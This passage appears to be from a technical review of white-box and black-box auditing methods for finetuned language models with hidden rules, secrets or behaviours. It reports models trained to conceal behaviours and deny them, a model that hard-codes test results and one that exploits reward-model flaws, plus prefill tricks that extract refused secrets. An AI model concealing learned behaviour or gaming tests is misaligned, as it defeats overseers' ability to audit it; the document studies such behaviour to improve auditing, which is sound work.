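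For example, when the model that approves only used cars read the description of the used white BMW, the strongest autoencoder features included ones for car models, the BMW brand, vehicle safety and the car's condition. But the description mentions the car's condition whether or not the rule depends on it, so GPT-5.1 had no way to tell which features mattered. As with text inversion, the tool shows what is in the prompt, and the reader has to guess what the model does with it.

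On the same BMW, RelP scored condition 7.85 and price 6.82, which seem too close to be much help on their own. Across all 80 models, condition averaged 2.5 when the rule didn't use it and 9.0 when it did, while price averaged 7.3 and 15.7. The BMW's scores therefore roughly fit a rule that uses condition but not price. An auditor who compared RelP's scores across models with different rules could probably interpret them better than GPT-5.1, which saw only one model at a time.

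Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the score from a single car could identify the fields in a model's rule. RelP's AUROC averaged 0.90 over all ten fields, while the autoencoders scored at or barely above 0.50, the level of guessing. The autoencoder scores were based on how often feature descriptions mentioned a field, so the autoencoders may contain useful information that the descriptions miss.

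### Better use of the same ten queries

RelP's higher accuracy doesn't prove that it supplied information that wasn't already in D, because the proposition is about ideal predictors and GPT-5.1 isn't one. For example, a tool that checked the ten examples and printed "every approved car was used" would add no information to D, but it might well help GPT-5.1 find the rule.

One of Pando's baselines, a simple program, helps test this. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards any that disagree with one of the ten answers, and lets the rest vote on each new description. It has no access to the model's internals and doesn't read its explanations.

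| Method | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone, read by GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Queries alone, tree voting | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| RelP scores, read by GPT-5.1 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

For the models with false explanations, tree voting came within 0.2 points of RelP. Averaged over all three groups, RelP beat GPT-5.1 given only the queries by 4.9 points and tree voting by 2.0 points. So more than half of RelP's advantage over GPT-5.1 could come from making better use of the ten queries.

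Tree voting has an unfair advantage because it uses the fact that every rule is a decision tree with at most four levels. GPT-5.1 was told only to look for a pattern and keep it simple. An auditor facing a real hidden behaviour wouldn't know its form either.

There is also good evidence that RelP supplies some new information. A single car and its answer reveal almost nothing about which field decided the answer, yet RelP's scores from a single car identify the fields in the rule quite well. For models without explanations, its field F1 was also 10.4 points higher than tree voting's. This comparison is a little rough because the program counts as naming a field if the surviving trees use it more often than average. RelP evidently detects something about the weights, but this improves the accuracy of the predictions less than the main comparison suggests.

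Zhong and colleagues' automated search for a better method fits this view. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and test 78 variants over about 25 hours. The first to beat RelP took the highest-scoring fields and searched the ten examples for cut-offs that fitted the answers, much as tree voting does. The final version reached 82.7% on the car models, against 80.7% for RelP and 76.2% for tree voting. It also asked each model for its reasons, so the improvement didn't come only from combining RelP with a better search. A cleaner test would be to add RelP's scores to the tree-voting program, giving more votes to trees that use high-scoring fields.

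With only three queries, RelP scored about ten points higher than GPT-5.1 given the queries alone, and the gap narrowed as the number of queries grew. White-box access helps most when queries are scarce, but an auditor with full access to a model can usually run as many as they like.

### The same predictions with and without internal evidence

Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result from mathematics in *PatternMiner*. In their system, an AI agent trains small models on mathematical examples, then studies the models for patterns that might suggest conjectures. They tested whether an agent writes better rules by looking inside a model than by looking at the model's predictions.

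The model in this test was a small transformer that receives permutations, which are reorderings of a list of whole numbers. It has to choose two neighbouring values to swap so that a quantity called a Schubert structure constant is positive. Two agents received the same predictions and tools, and each had an hour to write a rule for choosing a valid swap. One also received evidence about the model's attention heads, which move information between positions. For pairs of examples, this agent could see how the model's prediction changed when a head's output on one example replaced its output on the other.

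Zeng and colleagues tried both rules on 249 new pairs. The rule from the agent with internal evidence gave two valid swaps in 214 pairs, and the rule from the agent without it did so in 174. Both rules succeeded on 168 pairs. The first also succeeded on another 46, and the second on another six.

Both conditions had the same black-box information, so the comparison is matched in the way needed to address the elicitation confounder. However, Zeng and colleagues ran only one session per condition. Both rules used the same type of inequality, and the better one added further tests to choose among the swaps that satisfied it. An agent without internal evidence might have thought of those tests on a second attempt. Running each condition ten or twenty times might settle whether the internal evidence made the difference, but testing more pairs wouldn't.

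The score measures whether a swap is mathematically valid, not whether the model would choose it. Some inputs may have several valid swaps, so a rule could score perfectly and still choose different swaps from the model. The experiment is evidence that internal information can help someone solve a problem the model has learned to solve, but it doesn't show that either agent recovered the model's own rule.

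### Models trained not to confess

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on behaviours more like the ones auditors fear, such as quietly promoting Russia's interests or inventing citations. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 14 behaviours, and each appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. The versions differ in how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned to hide it.

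Half the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which somebody had observed it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess. They trained some only on rewritten replies with the confessions removed. For the others, they used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) to also penalise the original confessions, and these models confessed less.

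An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with each model and usually had one extra tool. It then wrote ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Extra black-box techniques, such as starting the model's reply for it, made no difference when the agent used them unaided. When another model generated many varied prompts for the same techniques, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, higher than with any white-box tool.

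The baseline set by asking therefore depends on the questions, and a white-box method may look good only because the questions were poor. In one set of models, the agent spotted opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. Activation oracles found the behaviour in 14 runs, and two of the black-box techniques with generated prompts found it in 15.

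How a model was trained affected the success rate at least as much as the tool did. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession, but they made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On the models trained with KTO, agents with white-box tools succeeded three to four percentage points less often than agents without them.

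Models trained on documents may be easier to audit because the documents describe the behaviour. A tool that does well only on these models could be recovering that description rather than finding how the model behaves. The car models are closer to models trained on conversations, because their training data contained thousands of decisions but no statement of the rule, unless they were trained to explain themselves.

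A tool can fail in AuditBench even when it finds relevant evidence, because the agent may not follow up on it. One model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder highlighted features for competitive programming and its input formats, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. AuditBench also doesn't limit the number of questions or control how the models explain themselves, so it is better at measuring what helps an auditor than at isolating what only a white-box method can find.

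### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of model that use a piece of information but won't reveal it. The first plays the guessing game Taboo with a secret word. The second answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows an instruction written in base64 but refuses to disclose it.

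A small language model acts as the auditor and guesses the secret from one exchange with the tested model, with or without extra evidence. In the hardest test, the exchange starts with a demand for the secret, which the tested model usually refuses. The most successful black-box technique gets the tested model to write the user's next message, beginning with words such as "Yes, it's:". The training against disclosure seems to apply mainly when the model is writing as the assistant.

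| Evidence given to the auditor | Secret word | User's gender | Encoded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1.1 | 50.5 | 13.4 |
| Best white-box tool | 4.1 | 87.0 | 52.2 |
| The model writing as the user | 7.2 | 97.7 | 96.8 |

The first two columns give the percentage of correct guesses, and random guessing would score 50% on gender. The last column gives a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses. The black-box row shows that a better way of asking revealed two secrets almost every time. Without that row, the white-box tools would seem to have revealed secrets that asking could not.

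No method worked well on the secret words in this test. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model may not need to represent the word to refuse a demand for it, so its activations don't contain the word. When the model gave a hint, the auditor guessed the word correctly 42.1% of the time from the hint alone and about 85% of the time with the best white-box tools. Applying the same tools to the base model made the guesses worse, so the extra information came from finetuning.

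Even this comparison gives the auditor only one hint. A person who heard two, that alchemists tried to make the substance from lead and that it never tarnishes, would soon guess gold. Cywiński and colleagues accept that a longer conversation could expose the secrets, which makes it hard to show that anyone needs the white-box tools. They also found that when they trained an earlier version of the Taboo models without unrelated chat data, the activations were so biased towards the secret that white-box tools looked unrealistically effective. They trained the final version on ten ordinary chat examples for every example that teaches the secret.

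Other tests on Taboo models do not compare their methods with simply asking the model for the secret word. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports that the logit lens often gave the word a high probability in the later layers while the model was writing. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared the activations of each of 21 Taboo models with the base model's on the same 500 game transcripts. Similar activations were grouped to find groups that appeared only after finetuning. For 17 models, at least one of these groups had the secret word among its four closest tokens, and for 12 of those models it was the closest.

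Running the base model on the same transcripts is a good control for text inversion, since both models read the same hints, but it doesn't address the elicitation confounder. An auditor with 500 transcripts full of hints could probably name most of the words without looking at any activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on all three kinds of secret, using the prompts that demand the secret. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool and 7% for the best black-box technique. This is the strongest evidence in the suite that a white-box method can find something that asking doesn't. But the comparison isn't exact, because they tested 20 Taboo models and took the other methods' scores from Cywiński and colleagues, who averaged over three. The earlier scores also depended on guesses by a model with only four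 billion parameters, while the oracle answered directly. Cywiński and colleagues' black-box techniques did noticeably better when they asked for the word in another language, so a fair comparison would include those prompts too.

The oracle scored 59 on the encoded instruction, a little better than the 52 of the best earlier white-box tool but far below the 97 from having the model write as the user. Any base64 decoder will reveal this instruction, so Karvonen and colleagues are wrong to include it when they write that none of the three secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that couldn't decode base64 because the task would otherwise have been trivial. A high score on this task therefore shouldn't count as recovering a rule stored in the weights.

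## Ruling out answers that come from the interpreting model

A verbalizer can get an answer right using only its own knowledge, even if the target model wouldn't reveal that answer when asked. For example, if the activations come from a target model that has just read "My name is Mohammad Aziz", the verbalizer could reasonably guess from the name alone that the man is from Pakistan, whatever the target model has learned about him.

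A text-only reader should reveal when the verbalizer is guessing from a name, because it can make the same guess. But if the reader has less knowledge than the verbalizer or is less likely to answer, the gap between their scores will look like information from the activations. Teaching the target model facts that the verbalizer would guess wrong is safer.

### Invented people

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people, for this purpose. They gave each person a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models then wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all. Li and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on these texts. At test time the finetuned model read only "My name is" and a name, so the prompt contained none of the facts.

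The dataset has three versions. In the first, the facts suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the facts among the people, and Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing. The third uses invented names and invented facts: Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. Li and colleagues finetuned a separate target model on each version and tested the same two methods as before, LIT and Patchscopes. These are the accuracies for country of origin:

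| Facts in the target's training data | Text-only reader | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Wholly invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, LIT scored twice as high as the text-only reader, partly because the text-only reader lost marks for its longer answers. LIT's score fell sharply when the facts no longer suited the names. A tester with only the first row would probably conclude that LIT was reading the target's knowledge.

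Li and colleagues also scored LIT's answers about the shuffled model against the original, unshuffled countries, and LIT got 0.94. It almost always gave the country that suited the name, even though the target model had learned a different one.

Patchscopes seemed to do better on two of the shuffled facts, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. But it gets many attempts at each question, and there are few popular sports to guess from. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary chat model the same number of attempts and no activations, it scored 0.19 on both.

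The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the invented facts fairly well, scoring 0.86 on countries and 0.50 on board games when completing sentences about the people. But a verbalizer that was never trained on the word "Zephyrball" may be unable to produce it, even if the activations represent that sport clearly. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its answers are ordinary words. In both versions, the model also doesn't need to recall Gravos Brixuna's country to process "My name is Gravos Brixuna", so the activations may not contain it. PersonaQA therefore gives strong evidence that LIT's 0.72 came mostly from guessing, and weaker evidence that LIT can't read learned facts at all.

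### A verbalizer that knows more than its target

If the verbalizer fails because it doesn't know the invented world, teaching it about that world should help. Li and colleagues made a larger invented dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact. They finetuned the verbalizer on 160 of the people before its usual LIT training, then tested it on the other 40, whom the target model had learned about. LIT's accuracy rose from zero to an average of 0.24 over the six kinds of fact. A linear probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged 0.25.

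The verbalizer may have improved because the extra training gave it the vocabulary to report what it read, or because it learned a list of answers to guess from. Guessing at random from ten answers would score 0.1.

Li and colleagues then ran the test in reverse. The verbalizer still knew the invented people, but the target was now an ordinary Llama model that had never read about them. LIT averaged 0.27 and scored 0.45 on favourite foods, even though the correct answers can't have come from the target's knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. That standard is a little strict, because even a verbalizer that read nothing would sometimes guess correctly from such a short list, though it would still be stating facts that the target never learned. The 0.24 and 0.27 aren't strictly comparable, because the reverse test used names the verbalizer had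 learned.

To apply the reverse test to the car models, a tester asks the verbalizer for the rule using activations from the target model, then asks again using activations from the base model, which never learned a rule. If the answer is "yes if the car is used" both times, the verbalizer is probably supplying the rule itself. A tester can also use a target trained to approve only new cars. The verbalizer's answer should then change if it is reading the rule from the activations, but not if it is relying on prior assumptions about sensible car buying.

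### Activation oracles on shuffled facts

Karvonen and colleagues responded to these results in December 2025 by reporting a more positive one. The original dataset wasn't public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with advice from its creators. Their version covers 100 people, with 500 biographies and interviews for each. The shuffle changed Ahmed Hassan, for example, from an Egyptian who liked koshari to an Italian who liked jollof rice. They trained their activation oracles on the original models, then used the oracles, without further training, on copies of those models finetuned on the shuffled facts.

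On the three open models, the oracles gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a version with no oracle training. Accuracy rose as Karvonen and colleagues added more kinds of training data. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference.

It isn't clear why Haiku's score was so much higher. The Haiku oracle used activations from a single middle layer, and its developers trained all of its weights instead of a LoRA add-on. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that either the oracle's training or the way Haiku stored the facts might explain the gap.

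Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the finetuned open models' knowledge was brittle. The models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. If an oracle misses a fact that the model stores in a form it can use only for certain questions, the miss is weak evidence of a fault in the oracle. However, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the finetuned models themselves. Karvonen and colleagues think the oracles may have reached information that the models could not reliably use in that format.

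The highest possible score is also unknown. A probe would normally provide an estimate, but many of the facts applied to only three to five people, too few to train one. The nearest available figure is the 25% that Li and colleagues' probe reached. If 25% were the limit, 14% would be a respectable result. That figure is only a rough guide, because the probe was used on a different model with different facts, and the Haiku oracle scored above 25%.

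Shuffling breaks the link between a name and a fact but doesn't make all the facts equally common, so an oracle that answers "football" for everyone will be right about every football fan. Li and colleagues created the wholly invented version partly for this reason, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't use it. The 5% baseline helps, but it comes from an untrained model, which may also be worse at giving short, sensible guesses. A better baseline would be to run the trained oracle on the original model with the same names, since any accuracy there would have to come from guessing.

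The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues tested older methods and found almost no sign that these methods could read facts stored only in the weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on more varied data and probably recovered some of these facts, but missed most. The oracles also tend to answer even when they are wrong, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. A verbalizer's answer is therefore often a guess, so a right answer is weaker evidence when it was easy to guess.

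Suppose a verbalizer reads a person's country from the activations 14% of the time and otherwise guesses from the name. Its guess for Mohammad Aziz is Pakistan 90% of the time and France 2% of the time.

- If the target learned that Aziz comes from Pakistan, the verbalizer is right with probability 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.914. A verbalizer that only guesses is right with probability 0.90, so a right answer is almost no evidence of reading.
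- If the target learned that he comes from France, the verbalizer is right with probability 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.02 = 0.157, compared with 0.02 for one that only guesses. A right answer is now about eight times as likely from a verbalizer that can read.

Pando's randomly chosen rules have the same advantage as shuffled facts.

### Censored facts in Chinese models

Shuffling works only when the tester chooses what the target model learns. With an ordinary commercial model, the verbalizer usually shares most of the target's knowledge, because developers build it from a copy of the target.

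Researchers met this problem when they tried activation oracles on Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models contain information about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, but often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The researchers hoped that an oracle could extract this information. They asked the model about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, then questioned the oracle about the model's activations.

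The oracle always distinguished the sensitive prompts from banal ones, and its answers described the model as hiding information. But the oracle had started as a copy of Qwen3 and had the same factual knowledge. An ordinary copy of Qwen3, given the conversation but not the activations, did about as well on most of the prompts. On Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, it gave more detail about what the model was leaving out.

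The researchers also ran the oracle without any activations, and it revealed censored information more readily than it did before it was trained to answer questions about hidden instructions and model behaviour. That training seems to have weakened the oracle's own censorship. The experiment used only three sensitive prompts, but it shows that when the oracle states a true fact that the target model knows and refuses to say, the fact may have come from the oracle's weights rather than the target's activations.

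Someone who only wants the censored facts doesn't need to know where they came from, but the source matters if the same oracle will later have to find something it doesn't already know, such as a rule that a developer added in a private finetuning run. In either case, leaving out the activations is an easy check, and any answer the oracle still gives without them needs better evidence.

### Oracles that miss their own model's secret

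A verbalizer can also fail to report information that the activations contain, which might lead a tester to conclude that the target model never learned the rule. Training an oracle on the target model's own activations might reduce this risk, since the oracle would adapt to that model's peculiarities.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that this made the problem worse. They finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained oracles with the same method and questions, changing only the model that supplied the activations.

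The clearest results came from Taboo models that readily gave hints and were finetuned only on the game. The table shows how often each oracle recovered the secret word, averaged over the five words and five kinds of prompt. Close answers include near-synonyms, such as "banner" for "flag".

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or close |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 94% | 99% |
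| A Taboo model with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A Taboo model with the same word | 35% | 51% |

The problem depends on the word rather than the model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained further models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the opposite. The gaps were smaller for Taboo models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, partly because every oracle was worse at reading those models.

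This would be hard to notice in a real audit. An auditor who tested the "moon" oracle on models hiding other words would find that it worked reasonably well, but would then miss "moon". The oracle's confidence wouldn't give much warning either, because it often put most of its probability on one wrong word rather than spreading it over many words.

### Whether the word was still there

To show that the oracles were missing available information, Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the Taboo models' activations. The probes identified the right word at least 98% of the time, even when the model was answering an unrelated question, such as what 15 times 27 is.

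They then trained probes inside the oracles, after the oracles had received the activations. When the Taboo model was giving a hint, these probes identified the word about 93% of the time in a late layer. The figure was 94% for the oracle trained on the base model, and guessing would give 20%. By this measure, an oracle that failed to say "moon" still contained information that distinguished the "moon" models from the others.

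Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their first set of probes may have learned to recognise individual models rather than the secret words. Finetuning leaves many traces in a model, and some have nothing to do with the secret. The examples for each word came from only four finetuned models, and all four appeared in both the training and test data. A probe could therefore learn to recognise each model's traces and give the right label without detecting anything about the word itself. The near-perfect score on arithmetic questions makes this quite plausible. The same concern applies to the probes inside the oracles, where the examples for each word came from just two models.

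They partly address the concern by testing probes on kinds of models and prompts not used in training, and they report that the probes transfer well. A probe that had memorised one checkpoint shouldn't transfer this way. But the models for a given word shared much of their training data, so they may also share traces unrelated to the word's meaning. Training several "moon" models on separately written data and leaving one out for testing would be more convincing.

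The main claim doesn't depend on the probes. The oracle trained on the base model could name the secret word from the same activations, so they must have contained that information. It also did well when Bersia and Gaintseva replaced the Taboo models' replies with fixed phrases such as "I understand." This rules out text inversion, because the text was then identical for every secret word.

The oracle seems to take in the information but lose it before producing an answer. The oracles are LoRA add-ons, so researchers can switch off the add-on in some layers and leave the rest running. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word the most, while switching it off in the early layers didn't help and sometimes lowered that probability. The logit lens also showed the word's rank among possible outputs worsening from the middle layers onwards.

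### Oracles without a clean base model

If the oracle starts as a copy of a model trained never to write "moon", it may avoid the word for the same reason the target does. Inherited secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found a similar blind spot for behaviours that involve no secrecy.

Fornasiere and colleagues used target models that were versions of the open model OLMo 2 with about one billion parameters. One family of models had a preference for Italian food, and another had a fixation on military submarines. The seven models in each family learned the same behaviour through different training methods. The researchers trained one oracle on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on a version of OLMo with neither behaviour. They gave the target models generic prompts, then asked a language model to name the unusual behaviour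 from the oracles' descriptions.

The Italian-food oracle consistently missed the preference for Italian food, whichever method had produced it, but detected the submarine fixation about as well as the clean oracle did. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. If oracles simply inherited their starting model's habits, the Italian-food oracle should, if anything, have reported the preference for Italian food too often.

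Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the oracle learns to ignore whatever is always present during its training. Their account amounts to splitting a target model's activation for a prompt x into three parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x) + q(x)

Here μ is the model's average activation, δ(x) reflects the topic of the prompt, and q(x) is the trace of the unusual behaviour. The oracle's training questions are about the text, so the right answers depend on δ(x) and never on μ, and the oracle learns to disregard μ. If the model that supplies the training activations has the unusual behaviour, such as a preference for Italian food, q(x) is also present in every example and never part of the right answer, so the oracle learns to disregard it too. An oracle trained on activations from a model without the behaviour doesn't learn to disregard q(x), so it can still report it when it appears.

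They offer this as an intuition and haven't tested it directly. It fits the Taboo results, including the finding that oracles trained on other Taboo models did somewhat worse than those trained on the base model. All the Taboo models keep a secret, so an oracle trained on any of them might learn to ignore some of the information it needs. Fornasiere and colleagues confirmed both effects on Taboo models made from Gemma 2 9B. But with prompts unrelated to the game, none of their oracles could recover the secret words, not even those trained on the clean model.

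In the original oracle experiments, the oracles had not been trained on activations from a finetuned model. Karvonen and colleagues presented this as a difficulty, but Fornasiere and colleagues argue that it probably helped. Researchers who build a model organism always have the clean model it came from, but an auditor may not. If a behaviour emerged during the original training or developed gradually over several later stages, there may be no earlier version without it. Fornasiere and colleagues studied the worst case, in which the oracle's model showed the behaviour at full strength. They don't know how well an oracle trained on an early version, where the behaviour is weak or rare, would read a later one.

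A clean base model exists for the used-car rule, so a tester should train the oracle on it. The tester could also train a second oracle on the finetuned car model to learn how much the method depends on having a clean version. If only the first oracle finds the rule, the method may not work on a model whose history is unknown.

### Describing activations well enough to rebuild them

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits them to information that researchers already know how to label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which need no labelled answers. One model, the verbalizer, learns to describe activations well enough for a second model, the reconstructor, to rebuild them from the description alone. Both models start as copies of the target. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain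 a good deal of information about it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over many examples. A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

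Training happens in two stages. The verbalizer has never received an activation as input and at first writes nonsense, so the first stage gives it examples to imitate. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many passages that break off partway and lists what a language model might be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes new descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write ones that help the reconstructor reproduce the activations, while the reconstructor also keeps improving.

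The second stage does not reward descriptions for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false statements about the text the target model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. In the version built for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. The researchers advise readers to look for themes and to put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring words, because such claims are more often true.

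The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations strongly enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time. So this description captured something that influenced the answer, though it may have been wrong in other ways.

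A false statement about what the target model learned in training is much harder to catch than a false statement about a text, which anyone can check by reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains, and one of their tests shows why this is difficult to rule out.

In that test, AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Some of its training documents described a fictional Oxford study of these flaws. Agents using a natural language autoencoder could find out why the model behaved as it did without seeing its training data, and some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study. The autoencoder's own training texts didn't mention the study, but its verbalizer had started as a copy of the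 audited model, so its weights already contained information about the study.

The descriptions could therefore have come from the activations or from the verbalizer. An auditor may not mind, because the knowledge originated in the audited model either way. Researchers could find out which it was by running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned the Oxford study, the activations weren't the source.

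This result also suggests that blind spots aren't inevitable, since the verbalizer came from a model with the hidden behaviour and still reported it. The different training method may explain this, or the behaviour may have left a trace that varied more between prompts than a secret word's does. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only activation oracles, so a direct comparison with the verbalizer would be useful.

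### False descriptions that rebuild activations

Claude writes the examples for the first stage of training by guessing at another model's thoughts. The second stage might correct wrong guesses, because a false description should make an activation harder to rebuild. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by giving an autoencoder bad examples.

Some kinds of bad example did little harm. In one experiment, the researchers ended every example with "Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat this sentence, but stopped within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

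In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one autoencoder on these false statements and another on Claude's honest guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were true of the text the target model had read.

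| Examples used in the first stage | FVE after first stage | Final FVE | Plausible claims after first stage | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder trained on falsehoods rebuilt activations almost as well as the honest version, even though more than 99% of its claims were implausible. During reinforcement learning, the honest version's share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds. A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a description is true.

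The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that a few true details may account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word matters a great deal for reconstructing the activation. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each example, which describes the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second explanation is that Claude may tend to invent similar falsehoods about similar texts, which would let the reconstructor learn which falsehoods go with which activations.

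Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions could still contain a code made of false statements, because a false statement about "Portuguese fishing villages" means the same thing in French. A better test would replace each false statement with a different false statement on the same theme. A sharp drop in the FVE would show that the original false statements carried information.

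The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and its honest version was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The share of false claims may well be lower in larger systems. Still, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder made far more true claims than these small ones despite its lower FVE (0.61), so a higher FVE does not guarantee more true claims. If an autoencoder's description of the car model mentions a preference for used cars, the tester should check that claim against the model's decisions, however well the autoencoder reconstructs the activation from the description.

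## Telling the training topic from the learned rule

Model diffing compares a finetuned model with its base model to find what changed. A tester gives both models the same text and subtracts the base model's activations or output scores from the finetuned model's. Anything both models compute identically from the text cancels out. If the text has nothing to do with cars but the difference is still related to cars, that information can't have come from the prompt, so training must have put something about cars into the weights.

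That something may be no more than the subject of the training data. An auditor could make three different claims about the used-car model:

1. Its training data was about cars.
2. Its answers depend on a car's condition.
3. It answers yes if the car is used and no if it is new.

A model that approves only new cars fits the first two claims, but one that approves any car under $52,500 fits only the first, so an auditor who has established just the first claim still has most of the audit to do.

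Diffing can also reveal changes that nobody intended. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes two methods applied to a model finetuned to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods revealed that the model now wrote shorter, less detailed replies and sometimes repeated itself or broke off. These were real side effects of the finetuning, but neither method detected the assumption about the user.

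### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how easily a tool can find the topic. They ran each finetuned model and its base model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and kept only the first five tokens of each passage. At each of these positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

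m = average of [h_ft(x) − h_base(x)]

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses this average in two ways. The first is to turn it into words with Patchscopes and the logit lens. For a model finetuned on false tips about baking cakes, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". The second is to steer the finetuned model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answers unrelated requests. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model finetuned on risky financial advice started promoting high-growth stocks.

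An agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It received the words and the steered replies, and in some runs it could also send prompts to both models. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| Evidence given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
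| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent's lead over the black-box agent is large, but its 91% mostly measures how often it could identify the subject, because a grade of 2 required only the topic. For the 20 models finetuned on false documents, an answer such as "cake baking" was enough, and higher grades required particular false facts, such as the advice to bake at 450°F. For the six models finetuned on bad advice, the agent earned a 2 by naming the field or by noticing that the advice was bad.

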